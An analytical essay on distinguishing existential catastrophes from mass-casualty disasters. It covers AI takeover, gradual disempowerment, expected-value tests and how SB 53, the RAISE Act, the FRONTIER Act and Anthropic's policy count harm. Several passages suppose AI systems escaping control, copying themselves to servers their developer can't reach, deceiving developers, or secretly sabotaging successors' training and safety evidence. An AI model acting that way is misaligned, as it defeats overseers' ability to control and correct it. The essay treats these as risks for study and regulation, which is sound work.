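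A weak point in the gradual disempowerment argument is its claim that everyone would lose power. According to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners of capital, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax them. Businesses and politicians whose AI systems truthfully warned them that they were going to lose power would also have every reason to prevent it. The more likely result is extreme inequality, with a small group of people in charge. The critique estimates that the disempowerment of all humans despite successful technical alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

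This is a serious objection to the forecast, but a weaker defense of using death counts to distinguish existential catastrophes from mass-casualty disasters. A small group that used AI to hold power forever would resemble Greaves's dictatorship and might also kill very few people.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include feedback that makes the danger worse, but not the strikes, political movements and changes of attitude that could slow or reverse it. Jedlička is right that there is little historical support for such passivity. Resistance would make catastrophe less likely, but it could also lead to major conflict, in which case deaths would occur much earlier. Judged by casualties alone, a society that fought and kept its freedom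 might therefore seem worse off than one that gave it up peacefully.

### Whether disempowerment is as bad as extinction

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes three forms of disempowerment, which *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's power to get desirable things. In disenfranchisement, they play the key role in determining humanity's future. Permanent domination that made most lives miserable would clearly belong in the same category as extinction, and might be worse. Disenfranchisement is harder to classify, because people could live very well in a future that AI systems had chosen.

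*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gives a reason to expect AI to treat humanity decently. Farm animals suffer as a side effect of extracting something valuable from them, but technologically mature AI would have no practical use for humanity and so would lack that reason to mistreat it. It would also have no practical reason to keep people alive. *Levels of Doom* lists extinction, disempowerment and a good future as separate outcomes, and notes that not everyone would consider disempowerment undesirable.

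*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) rejects the idea that contentment is enough. A slave lives under someone else's arbitrary power, and people once argued that if slaves could be happy without autonomy, there was no reason to free them. The comparison with slavery is a good reply to anyone who thinks only happiness matters, but it doesn't show that losing autonomy is as bad as extinction. Most people would rather live comfortably without political power than die, and many who can't vote out their government still think their lives are well worth living.

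On the total view, how much value is lost under AI rule depends on where the future would take place. If it consists of 500 trillion lives on Earth and they go well, almost none of its value is lost. If it includes settlements around other stars, people who lived happily on Earth but could never leave might have lost nearly all of it. Greenblatt estimates that preserving the Earth would take less than a billionth of the available resources, and AI systems would decide what to do with the rest. Anyone who shares McMahan's intuition that failing to settle a second planet is far less bad than extinction will resist putting a comfortable life on Earth in the same category.

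The AI systems might also use those resources well. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* discusses Hans Moravec and Marvin Minsky's suggestion that artificial successors could be a desirable replacement for humans. Greaves points out that the successors themselves might not need to be sentient if they created many other beings with good lives. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that we should deliberately hand over most high-stakes decisions once AI systems are aligned, coherent and well tested, because this would be much better than keeping human control.

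*Why I am not a successionist* replies that humanity already has a reliable process of improvement and reflection, and that unless humanity is doomed, the risk of getting a replacement wrong is too high. This is a case for caution more than a claim that successors could not matter. It is strongest against an irreversible handover, because a mistake about whether the new minds were conscious or what they valued would be permanent. It also gives no support to the hope that a misaligned takeover will turn out well, since the systems taking over would have passed none of the tests that Bentham's Bulldog requires.

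Another objection is that nobody can observe permanence when it begins, as Greaves's secret lock-in illustrates. But forecasts of recovery after a war are uncertain too, and people can act on a probability. With the same figures as before, a takeover with only a 30 percent chance of being permanent has an expected loss of 135 trillion lives, more than twice that of the 99 percent war in the table. If people overthrew the regime against the odds, Greaves would describe this as a catastrophe followed by enormous good luck, and their success would not show that the takeover had been a minor risk.

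Permanent disempowerment might or might not destroy most of the future's value, so forecasters have reason to distinguish it from extinction. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) does so by collecting separate benchmarks for human extinction and for AI capture of humanity's available resources.

### Missed lock-ins and false alarms

Governments that rely on a death count can miss a lock-in during the only period when they could prevent it. While people can still switch systems off, change the law or replace their leaders, nobody may have died, so a rule that requires many deaths in a single incident would not apply. If many people die later, perhaps nobody will have the power to respond. On the total view, this error could lose most of the value of the future.

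A vague category also causes problems. A party that loses an election can claim that the people have lost control of their future, and a company's critics can describe any new software as disempowering. If every such claim counted as a warning of existential catastrophe, officials would have no way to set priorities, and the public might learn to ignore the serious warnings. Most false alarms can be corrected later, but a government could use one about a takeover to justify emergency powers that it never gives up.

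Sienicki and Sienicki use a much narrower category, in which humanity permanently loses meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, along with any realistic means of regaining it. Delegation alone does not qualify, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A finance ministry that lets AI draft its budget has merely delegated a task if its staff can still check the draft, reject it and write another. If the staff leave and nobody else can do this, the ministry has become dependent on the system. Such dependence would be an existential catastrophe only if it extended across most of the world's important institutions, with no realistic way back.

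## Measures that could replace or supplement the death count

No formula that uses only the number of deaths can separate recoverable catastrophes from existential ones. Suppose the badness of an event is g(D), where D is the number of people it kills and g is any function. Two disasters that each kill 8.217 billion people then have the same badness, g(8.217 billion), even if humanity recovers from only one of them. A dictatorship that takes permanent control of the world without killing anyone has badness g(0), the same as if nothing had happened.

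### Steeper weights and a jump at 100 percent

A common way to adjust a death count is to give large tolls extra weight. *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* discusses proposals in which the social cost of an accident depends on the number of deaths raised to some power k. If k is 2, one accident that kills 100 people is as bad as 100 accidents that kill ten people each. The study finds too little justification for using any function of deaths, partly because accidents also signal future trouble. A minor leak at a reactor may kill nobody but reveal a fault that many other reactors share.

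If a disaster's score is the fraction of humanity killed, raised to the power k, then k would have to be about 69 for the last 1 percent of deaths to count for more than the first 99 percent. At that power, a one in 100 quintillion chance of extinction would count as worse than the certain death of half of humanity. Two disasters with equal death tolls would still get the same score, and a takeover that killed no one would score zero, the same as peace.

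A measure could also add a large penalty when the death toll reaches 100 percent. The penalty would apply only if a catastrophe killed everyone. It would not apply if one person survived in a bunker, although humanity would die out just as surely. Nor would it apply to universal sterility, or to a disaster that killed 99 percent of people and whose survivors never rebuilt.

### Four cases for comparing the alternatives

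Better measures need information that a death toll does not contain. The table applies five of them to four cases, each with Sagan's 500 trillion future lives at stake. In the case without recovery, the population stays at 83 million permanently, so 99 percent of those lives are never lived. The bloodless lock-in is the dictatorship described earlier, with lives worth a tenth as much and a 1 percent chance of an early overthrow.

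| Measure | 99% dead, full recovery | 99% dead, no recovery | Everyone dead | Bloodless lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths alone | 8.2 billion | 8.2 billion | 8.3 billion | 0 |
| Deaths plus expected future lives lost | 8.2 billion | 495 trillion | 500 trillion | 446 trillion |
| Share of the future's expected value lost | 0.002% | 99% | 100% | 89% |
| Bostrom's grid | Global, crushing | All generations, crushing | All generations, crushing | All generations, crushing |
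| Deaths and chance of recovery | 8.2 billion, 100% | 8.2 billion, 0% | 8.3 billion, 0% | 0, 1% |
| Absolute priority for existential outcomes (1 = worst) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

All five measures distinguish the disaster with full recovery from the other three cases. They differ in what a user must know or believe to apply them, and each gives strange results in some situations.

### Adding future lives to the count

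The most direct fix is to add the expected number of future lives lost to the death toll, which requires estimates of r and F. Future lives then dominate the score. Deaths make up only about one part in 60,000 of the score for extinction, and a one-in-a-million rise in the chance of extinction scores 500 million, more than a pandemic that is certain to kill 400 million people and leave the future intact. With Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 future lives, the same small rise would outweigh the deaths of everyone now alive. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) presents this as a reason to act, because on many theories of value even relatively small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value.

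In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley object that a government that followed the argument would cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk. It might also build sealed colonies whose residents trained to restart civilisation. Voters would not accept these policies, so Shulman and Thornley recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts the lives of people today.

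Shulman and Thornley consider a ten-year programme that costs the United States at most $400 billion and lowers the chance of a disaster that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. It would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, discounted at 7 percent a year for ten years, that is worth $646 billion. The assumed reduction in risk is a judgement, but the calculation shows that death counts can justify spending much more on prevention than governments do now. Shulman and Thornley think a policy based on this kind of calculation would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one based on future lives.

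Their method is less useful against a lock-in that kills nobody. They would let governments fund refuges, which mainly benefit later generations, as far as present citizens are willing to pay for them. Governments could extend this idea by asking people what they would pay to avoid a permanent dictatorship. The answers would value the loss without an estimate of F, but they would depend on how well people understood the question.

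An upper limit on how good the future can be would also keep the numbers manageable. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a utopia of a hundred billion happy people at any time, with peace, freedom and a restored natural world. Few people would give up that utopia for a gamble with a 99.9 percent risk of extinction and a 0.1 percent chance of something even better. If the whole future could be worth at most 100 billion present lives, in addition to the 8 billion people alive today, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would count for at most about 108,000 lives, a toll that a government can weigh against other dangers. But the choice of limit is a moral judgement, and it largely determines the size of that toll.

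### Greaves's expected-value test

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. They wanted the definition to settle whether a totalitarian regime qualifies when humanity has only a slight chance of escaping it. Under a definition that requires permanent loss, the answer is unclear before anyone knows whether humanity will escape.

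Greaves makes the idea precise. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X]).

Here V is value, and p stands for the probabilities that the evidence supports before the event C. p_C is p adjusted so that C happens, and p_X is p adjusted so that humanity immediately and painlessly dies out. The left side is the expected value that C removes. The bracket on the right is the expected value of humanity's future, and α is the fraction of it that an event must remove to qualify. Comparing the future with painless extinction leaves out value that doesn't depend on humanity, such as the pleasures of distant aliens.

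Greaves suggests that the cut-off α could be 90 percent but that 50 percent would also be reasonable. The choice decides whether the fourth case in the table counts as an existential catastrophe, because the lock-in removes 89 percent of expected value. Greaves thinks a small chance of escape should not disqualify a dictatorship, and 50 percent fits that judgement better. Any cut-off will be somewhat arbitrary, which Greaves considers appropriate for a vague concept.

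A yes-or-no test also doesn't show how large a loss is. Suppose that life under a dictatorship is worth nothing and that the chance of escape is 1 percent. The takeover destroys expected value equal to 495 trillion lives, and if the regime later closes the last escape route, the remaining 5 trillion are lost too. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept that such a regime would involve two existential catastrophes, since each event removes most of the expected value left before it. But the first loss is 99 times the second, so anyone choosing which to prevent needs to know the amounts as well as the label.

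We can adjust the probabilities for an event by conditioning, which means updating our beliefs as if we had learned that it happened, or by counterfactual imaging, which means changing only what the event would cause. The results differ in Greaves's secret lock-in, where the public doesn't know that the dictatorship is permanent. Suppose people think there is a 10 percent chance that it is, and value the future at 50 trillion lives if it is and 500 trillion if it isn't. The expected value is 455 trillion lives. Conditioning on the discovery of proof that the dictatorship is permanent lowers this to 50 trillion, a loss of 89 percent, so the discovery itself would count as an existential catastrophe at an α of 50 percent. Under imaging, the probability of lock-in stays at 10 percent, because the discovery doesn't cause it.

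Imaging avoids this because finding proof does not make the regime permanent, so the chance of permanence stays at 10 percent and the discovery causes no loss. Greaves prefers imaging for this reason but admits that conditioning need not lead to bad decisions, since there is plausibly no way to make the bad news less likely without also making good news less likely. The date of the evidence also matters. If everyone has known about a lock-in since 2010, probabilities from 2023 already include it, and the event appears to cause no loss. A natural solution is to judge the lock-in by the evidence available just before it happened.

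Greaves tests the definition on a deliberately unrealistic case of brief astronomical suffering. A sadist creates a vast number of people in this century, more than the expected number who will live after 2200, and tortures them all their lives. They have no descendants, and after 2200 everything returns to normal. This could remove as much expected value as extinction, so it meets the definition even though humanity's later prospects are intact. Greaves's preferred definition therefore requires the loss to be permanent. This condition focuses the definition on the cases people worry about, but the torture is just as bad without being permanent, so a government ranking harms by badness would have to leave the condition out.

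The expected value of the future may not exist. Wilkinson (2022), in *The unexpected value of the future*, shows how this can happen with the Pasadena game, a gamble that pays 2 with probability 1/2, −2 with probability 1/4, 8/3 with probability 1/8, and so on. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on, a series that can add up to any total depending on the order of its terms. Wilkinson argues that our evidence about the far future supports a distribution with a similar problem, which would leave both sides of Greaves's formula undefined. The paper also proposes an extension of expected value theory to deal with this. A regulator could avoid the problem more simply by considering only a fixed period and a limited range of values, but would then ignore whatever lies outside them.

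### Bostrom's grid

Bostrom's grid classifies risks by scope and severity, without arithmetic. Scope runs from a single person to a locality, the whole world, many generations and all generations. Severity runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing. Existential risks are those that are crushing for all, or nearly all, future generations.

The grid needs only rough judgements, and it puts a permanent dictatorship in the same box as extinction. But it can't rank the cases within a box, and it puts a disaster that kills 99 percent of people, followed by full recovery, alongside a pandemic that kills 1 percent. It also conflicts with person-affecting views, since it counts people who are never born as affected by extinction.

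IEET's *A New Typology of Risks* objects that the scope axis in an earlier version mixes space with time. Its personal, local and global categories describe how widely a harm spreads, while its transgenerational category describes how long the harm lasts. If rising seas permanently covered a small island, the loss would be local but would affect all the islanders' descendants. Separate axes for extent and duration would handle this case.

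### Scoring deaths and recovery separately

A simpler version of the same idea is to report both the death toll and the chance that humanity regains its prospects. These two numbers distinguish all four cases without an estimate of F. Someone with a strict person-affecting view can rely mostly on the death toll, while a supporter of the total view can combine both numbers with their own estimate of F.

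The two scores don't produce a ranking when they conflict. A disaster that kills a billion people and leaves a 99 percent chance of recovery scores worse on deaths than a takeover that kills nobody and leaves a 50 percent chance, but much better on recovery. To rank them, a government still has to judge how much the future is worth, though keeping the scores separate at least makes that judgement visible.

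Irreversibility alone is too broad a measure for the second score, since it would include the eradication of smallpox, which was meant to be permanent, and the extinction of a beetle species. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin reports that, under the European Union's code of practice for AI, developers are asked to consider whether damage would be difficult or impossible to reverse. Irreversible damage is a useful warning sign, but even a small harm can be permanent.

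In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) tried to score the severity and persistence of scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence is how hard the harm is to stop. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 relevant scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough to score.

Few of these scenarios gave any detail about persistence, so the researchers used the same estimate of economic damage for both axes, and the second score adds no information. The scale is logarithmic and reaches 100 at $550 trillion. If a disaster that killed 99 percent of people did 99 percent as much damage as that, it would score 99.97, so the scale has the same problem as Richardson's. Stix and colleagues found no numerical definition of existential catastrophe in the literature and describe their own boundary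 as illustrative. They also left human disempowerment out of the study because its nature is uncertain.

Their concept of persistence differs from recovery. They compare stopping a harm to interrupting a row of falling dominoes, which doesn't stand the fallen ones back up. A pandemic that ended after killing 99 percent of people would no longer be persistent in this sense, but the survivors might need thousands of years to rebuild.

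### Absolute priority for existential outcomes

A rule could also rank outcomes first by whether they are existential catastrophes and use deaths only to break ties. Bostrom's maxipok principle, under which altruists should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, is close to such a rule. Applying it requires no estimate of F. If the future matters as much as Bostrom thinks, the principle also correctly ranks the lock-in as worse than the 99 percent disaster with full recovery.

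If preventing existential catastrophe takes strict priority over preventing other deaths, even a tiny difference in its probability determines which policy ranks higher. Suppose one policy leads to a war that is certain to kill 99 percent of people, with full recovery guaranteed, and the alternative raises the chance of existential catastrophe by one in 10^30. Strict priority favours the policy that leads to war. Adding expected future lives lost to the death count favours the alternative, because 500 trillion lives divided by 10^30 is a minute fraction of one life. On that measure, the added risk would have to exceed about 1 in 61,000 to outweigh the deaths in the war.

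Even ordinary acts carry such probabilities. Greaves points out that helping someone cross the road could change who is later born, and so lead to a totalitarian takeover a century from now. Nobody can predict such effects, but under a rule of absolute priority, even the slightest difference between the probabilities of good and bad effects would settle the choice, and deaths would matter only if those probabilities were exactly equal.

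The rule can also do harm when the probabilities are large. *Beyond Existential Risk* imagines a world government that would cut the risk of extinction by terrorists from 1 percent to zero, but would permanently make the future 5 percent less valuable. If P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K is the expected value of the future if we do, the change in expected value is

(P_new − P_old) × K_old + P_new × (K_new − K_old).

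If K_old is 500 trillion lives, the government gains 5 trillion from greater safety but loses 25 trillion from the poorer future, so it is the worse choice by 20 trillion. Under maxipok, the rule of maximizing the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, it is still the right choice, because a 5 percent loss is too small to count as existential.

Maxipok would work well if nearly all possible futures were either extremely good or almost worthless. Bostrom has suggested that good civilisations might tend to improve until they are close to the best possible one. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that a dictator with lasting control could pursue almost any goal, including one that leads to a mediocre future, and that different groups might divide the future's resources between them. These are good reasons to expect many outcomes in between. A commenter on the forum post *Against Maxipok*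 argues that maxipok is only a rule of thumb and could be useful even if a stricter version is false. That seems right for an altruist choosing a cause, but a government that wrote it into law would lose the freedom to make exceptions.

### What regulators need from a measure

Officials need rules that refer to things they can observe. Deaths are easier to observe than the chance of recovery, which officials would have to infer from other facts. After a war, they could check whether several regions still had seed, fuel and engineers, and after a transfer of power to AI systems, whether people could still replace those systems. *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks* links its scale of severity to an earlier proposal to classify risks by how urgently they need preventing. Urgency is a particularly useful criterion for a lock-in, which a death toll may reveal too late.

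A public measure must also be acceptable to people who disagree about ethics. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) lists accommodating different values among the main challenges in studying existential risk, along with precise definitions and the dangers of exceptional measures to prevent catastrophe. Separate scores leave more room for disagreement than a single score that includes trillions of future lives. Using the single score requires accepting one view of how much unborn people matter, and it could make almost any emergency power seem justified.

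They are still open to manipulation. If F is 500 trillion, raising the estimated chance of recovery from 99.9 to 99.99 percent cuts the expected loss from 500 billion lives to 50 billion, and no evidence could distinguish the two estimates. An official who wanted to approve a dangerous project could choose the higher estimate. Broad bands such as "likely", "uncertain" and "unlikely" would leave less room for this, though people would argue about the borders between them. Death tolls are harder to manipulate, but a government could still shrink the toll of a war by leaving out deaths from the famine that followed.

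Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to Greaves that a purely descriptive definition of existential catastrophe, with no reference to value, might have advantages. Greaves considers two possible reasons. The first is that some scientific settings discourage explicit value judgements. Greaves would still keep the concept evaluative and use it to choose events, such as lock-in through AI, for separate, more factual study. The second is that a descriptive definition would let people with different values agree on which events are existential catastrophes, while disagreeing about how bad those events are. With an evaluative definition, they would agree on how bad such catastrophes are but disagree about which events qualify, and Greaves sees no clear advantage either way.

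Even extinction is hard to define without making value judgments. Mogensen imagines a future with no human bodies but billions of minds, originally copied from human brains, running on computers. Whether humanity has survived depends on why its survival matters. Someone who wants to conserve humanity as it is might say it hasn't, while someone who cares about which values govern the future might say it has. For disasters in the near future, the different definitions will usually give the same answer.

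Greaves sees a use for descriptive terms that pick out the most important cases. A legislature could decide that permanent loss of human control matters, then have engineers report whether people can switch a system off, how long that would take, and what would stop working if they did. It would need to choose the questions carefully, because if a rule required only an off switch, a company could comply by installing one that would be too disruptive to use.

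## How AI laws and company policies count catastrophic harm

Two American states have laws that define catastrophic risk from AI, and both use a casualty threshold of 50. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 in September 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act that December. A bill in Congress would apply almost the same threshold nationally. Human extinction and a chemical attack that killed 51 people would both count as catastrophes under all three.

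### Fifty people in a single incident

Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* finds that the two state laws define catastrophic risk identically. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model (one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) will materially contribute to 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human intervention to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be a crime if a person did it.

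The definition covers injuries and damage as well as deaths, so a cyberattack that destroyed $1 billion of equipment would count as catastrophic even if it hurt nobody. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. These duties are the same for any foreseen disaster above the threshold, from an attack on one train to human extinction, which would involve 166 million times as many deaths as the threshold requires.

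Fines also can't rise much with the scale of the potential harm. In California, a large developer that breaks its own framework or fails to report an incident can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. New York allows up to $3 million for repeat violations. A company that ignored a risk of extinction would therefore face the same maximum fine as one that ignored a risk of 60 deaths.

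Harm to people or property also affects what developers must report. By Gluck's account, loss of control of a model is a "critical safety incident" under the state laws only if it causes death, injury or loss of property. If a model copied itself to servers its developer couldn't reach and did nothing else for a month, the incident might not meet that condition. It could still be reportable if the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed materially increased risk. California normally gives developers 15 days to report, and New York gives them 72 hours. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, so a takeover in progress that posed no such danger could get the longer deadline.

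### The FRONTIER Act and the magnitude of extinction

The federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsored it, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is among its co-sponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill is meant to replace differing state rules with a uniform national standard.

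The bill has not become law. In August, co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a committee to take it up in September and wanted to add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September, none of the AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 19 November, Trahan announced a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service), so the July wording may change.

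The July text sets the threshold at death or serious injury to "more than 50 people", or more than $1 billion of property damage, again from a single incident. Unlike the states' lists, its list of critical safety incidents includes "loss of control of such model" without requiring deaths, injuries or damage, so the model that copied itself and then did nothing would be reportable under this text.

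This improves the chances of catching takeovers early, but it applies more to reporting than to prevention. Developers must write frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and evading control counts as one only if it could lead to the 50 casualties or the $1 billion of damage. A developer would have to explain how it would respond to a loss of control without casualties, but wouldn't clearly have to reduce the chance of one. The bill's definitions also leave out "loss of control", so developers and regulators could disagree about whether it had happened.

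The FRONTIER Act also differs by taking the size of a disaster into account. Private, independent verification organisations, licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would assess developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would check whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the "probability and magnitude" of both.

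To apply this test to a risk of extinction, a verifier must decide how bad extinction is. Suppose a verifier expects a model to save a million lives through medical research, and extinction is the only catastrophic risk. If the magnitude of extinction is the 8.3 billion deaths, the benefits outweigh the risk as long as the probability of extinction is below 1 in 8,300. If the magnitude also includes 500 trillion future lives, the probability must be below about 1 in 500 million. Two verifiers who agreed on every technical fact could therefore reach opposite conclusions about a model with a one-in-a-million risk.

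Future lives can also count as benefits. If the same model reduced the chance of extinction from engineered pandemics by one in 100 million, a verifier who counted all 500 trillion would add 5 million lives to its benefits, and the acceptable probability of extinction from the model itself would rise to about 1 in 83 million. A verifier who counted only present people would add 83 lives. Counting future generations in only the risks or only the benefits would bias the result.

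Legislators chose the threshold's figures to decide which incidents to cover, and the threshold gives a serious injury the same weight as a death. The figures therefore don't establish a dollar value for the death of everyone, even though dividing $1 billion by 50 people gives $20 million per casualty, or $166 quadrillion for the world's population.

The Under Secretary could settle the question by regulation, since the bill requires rules on the minimum content of assessments. Otherwise, each verifier would have to propose its own metrics when applying for a licence. The Under Secretary would have to find these metrics adequate and could consult expert panels on particular risks. Specialists in biology or computer security could help estimate the probability of a disaster, but they couldn't use that expertise to decide how much weight to give people who may never be born.

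Experience wouldn't correct a bad choice either. The Under Secretary could revoke a verifier's licence if the models it had approved turned out not to meet the standard. For a model that might kill 60 people, a few accidents could show that the verifier had been too lenient. But a verifier that had set the magnitude of extinction far too low might have a perfect record until a model caused extinction, when it would be too late to revoke the licence.

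### Anthropic's definition

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes AI companies' safety frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and European regulation. These laws require developers to choose their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so it is largely up to the companies to distinguish small catastrophes from large ones.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, defines catastrophic risks as risks of the most severe harms from advanced AI, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". This general definition has no casualty threshold. Anthropic explains in a footnote that it uses the term in its plain sense and addresses statutory thresholds, such as SB 53's, in separate compliance documents. A disaster with 51 deaths could therefore count as catastrophic in those documents without being the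 kind of event the main policy is about.

The definition mentions existential threats but doesn't separate them from other catastrophes. "Destabilization of global systems" could describe a ten-year financial collapse or one from which civilisation never recovered. The policy is more specific about novel chemical and biological weapons, where the concern is events with consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". That pandemic killed millions of people, but well under 1 percent of humanity. This threshold is much higher than 50 deaths, but it still puts a weapon that could cause another COVID-19 in the same category as one that could kill everyone.

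Anthropic comes closest to a test for existential catastrophe in its treatment of misaligned AI, where its concern is sabotage that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". For example, an AI system used inside a company might secretly alter how its successors are trained, or tamper with the evidence about their safety. This sabotage could meet the test even if nobody had died, because the harm is the increase in the odds. In that respect, Anthropic's test resembles Greaves's expected-value test.

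The two tests differ in what has to be permanent. Anthropic's wording requires an irreversible rise in the odds of a later catastrophe, though humanity could recover from the catastrophe itself. Sabotage that permanently raised the chance of a severe but survivable pandemic would meet Anthropic's test, but under Greaves's test it would be an existential catastrophe only if it removed most of the future's expected value.

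The policy also addresses disruptions to the global balance of power. Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate research in key fields, developers should be able to show that insiders cannot use it to cause catastrophic harm. It counts its own chief executive among those insiders. The recommendation is relevant to dictatorships established without bloodshed, since a small group with privileged access might be best placed to establish one. But it is meant for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to meeting all such recommendations if its competitors don't.

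Anthropic also publishes regular risk reports, in which it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision. They face the same problem as a verifier under the FRONTIER Act. A reader could check their reasoning much more easily if they stated how much worse they consider extinction than another pandemic like COVID-19.

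The company policy described earlier is closer to the laws because it puts all harm above its threshold of thousands of deaths or injuries in a single category, "severe."

### A top level that runs from a million deaths to extinction

The clearest example of merging mass-casualty disasters with existential catastrophe is a survey by MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The survey asked experts about 24 risks from AI. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely each level was between 2025 and 2030. For physical harm, the third level covers 1 to 99 deaths and the fourth goes up to a million. The highest level, "catastrophic", is ">1 million deaths or existential threat to humanity".

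One expert might give 5 points to the highest level because they expect a 5 percent chance of a pandemic that kills 2 million people, while another gives it 5 points because they expect a 5 percent chance of extinction. The first forecast implies 100,000 expected deaths and the second 415 million, but the survey records the same answer for both. Averaging the answers, as the researchers did, can't recover the difference. The experts also answered for a scenario in which governments and companies take practical steps to reduce risk. A step that turned certain extinction into a disaster with 2 million deaths would save billions of lives without changing the score.

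The scale comes closer to distinguishing recoverable from existential catastrophes when the harms kill nobody. It has separate columns for such things as privacy, human rights and democratic norms, and experts were to use the highest level reached in any column. The democracy column puts "authoritarian takeover" at the fourth level and "authoritarian lock-in" at the fifth. This distinction depends on permanence instead of deaths, and the column on physical harm has no equivalent.

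The table compares the definitions. A bloodless takeover here means permanent disempowerment by AI without any deaths.

| Definition | Least harm that qualifies | Does a bloodless takeover qualify? | Is extinction ranked above the least harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage | Only with enough damage to property | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Just over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage | As an incident to report, but as a catastrophic risk only with enough damage | Yes, but by an unspecified amount |
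| Anthropic, general definition | No number | Yes, if it counts as an existential threat | No |
| MIT FutureTech, highest level | More than 1 million deaths, or a harm of equal rank in another column | Yes | No |

### The case for a low threshold

Defenders of the laws can reply that the 50-death threshold only determines which harms the law covers, and extinction is far above it. Raising the threshold to a million deaths would not make anyone safer from extinction, but it would release developers from their duties over every smaller disaster. Gluck, who compares the laws from the perspective of companies that must comply with them, already considers 50 deaths a high threshold.

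A low threshold may even protect against extinction better than a high one. Prosecutors would struggle to show that extinction was a foreseeable result of releasing a particular model, and a company could call the idea speculative. They could much more easily show that a model gives dangerous help with nerve gas and that an attack could kill 50 people. If the company must then restrict that help and secure the model against theft, those precautions may also stop someone from using the model to make something far worse. Smaller disasters are also more common, so rules that cover them give regulators some practice before they face the most dangerous cases.

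Courts, like regulators, need harms they can observe. A judge can count the dead from death certificates, but no witness could testify reliably about humanity's chance of recovery. Death counts lose some of this advantage because the laws cover risks as well as completed harms. A court may have to decide whether 50 deaths were foreseeable when nobody has died, which also requires a forecast, though a much easier one than predicting the next million years.

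These are good reasons to keep a low threshold for applying the law, but they don't help a developer or regulator choose among the risks that meet it.

### Ranking and slow harms

Suppose a safety team has time for only one project. It could remove a 1 in 10 chance of an attack that kills 60 people, or a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction. The first project would prevent 6 expected deaths and the second 830,000. Expected deaths alone strongly favor the second project, even without considering future generations. But a threshold only distinguishes outcomes above a set number of deaths from those below it, and under the state laws either choice could be compatible with the company's published framework.

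The word "material" could make this worse, because none of the laws' definitions gives a probability at which a risk becomes material. If a court or a company decided that 1 in 10,000 was too unlikely to matter, it would leave out the risk of extinction and keep the risk of 60 deaths. A sensible reading would require a lower probability for greater harms, and regulators could say so in guidance without changing the threshold.

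Regulators have less freedom to change the casualty threshold. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the amounts of computing power, revenue and spending that bring a developer under the law, and California's Department of Technology may recommend updates to similar definitions. Neither provision covers the number of casualties or the requirement that the harm come from a single incident.

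That requirement excludes harm that builds up. If a model escaped its users' control at 2,000 sites and caused 40 deaths at each, 80,000 people would die without any site reaching the threshold. A court might treat the shared fault as one incident, but the definitions don't require it to. Gradual disempowerment is harder to fit into the definitions, because it may involve no fault or incident. A company that replaces its staff with AI hasn't damaged anyone's property in the relevant sense, and a citizen whose vote no longer affects policy hasn't suffered a serious injury.

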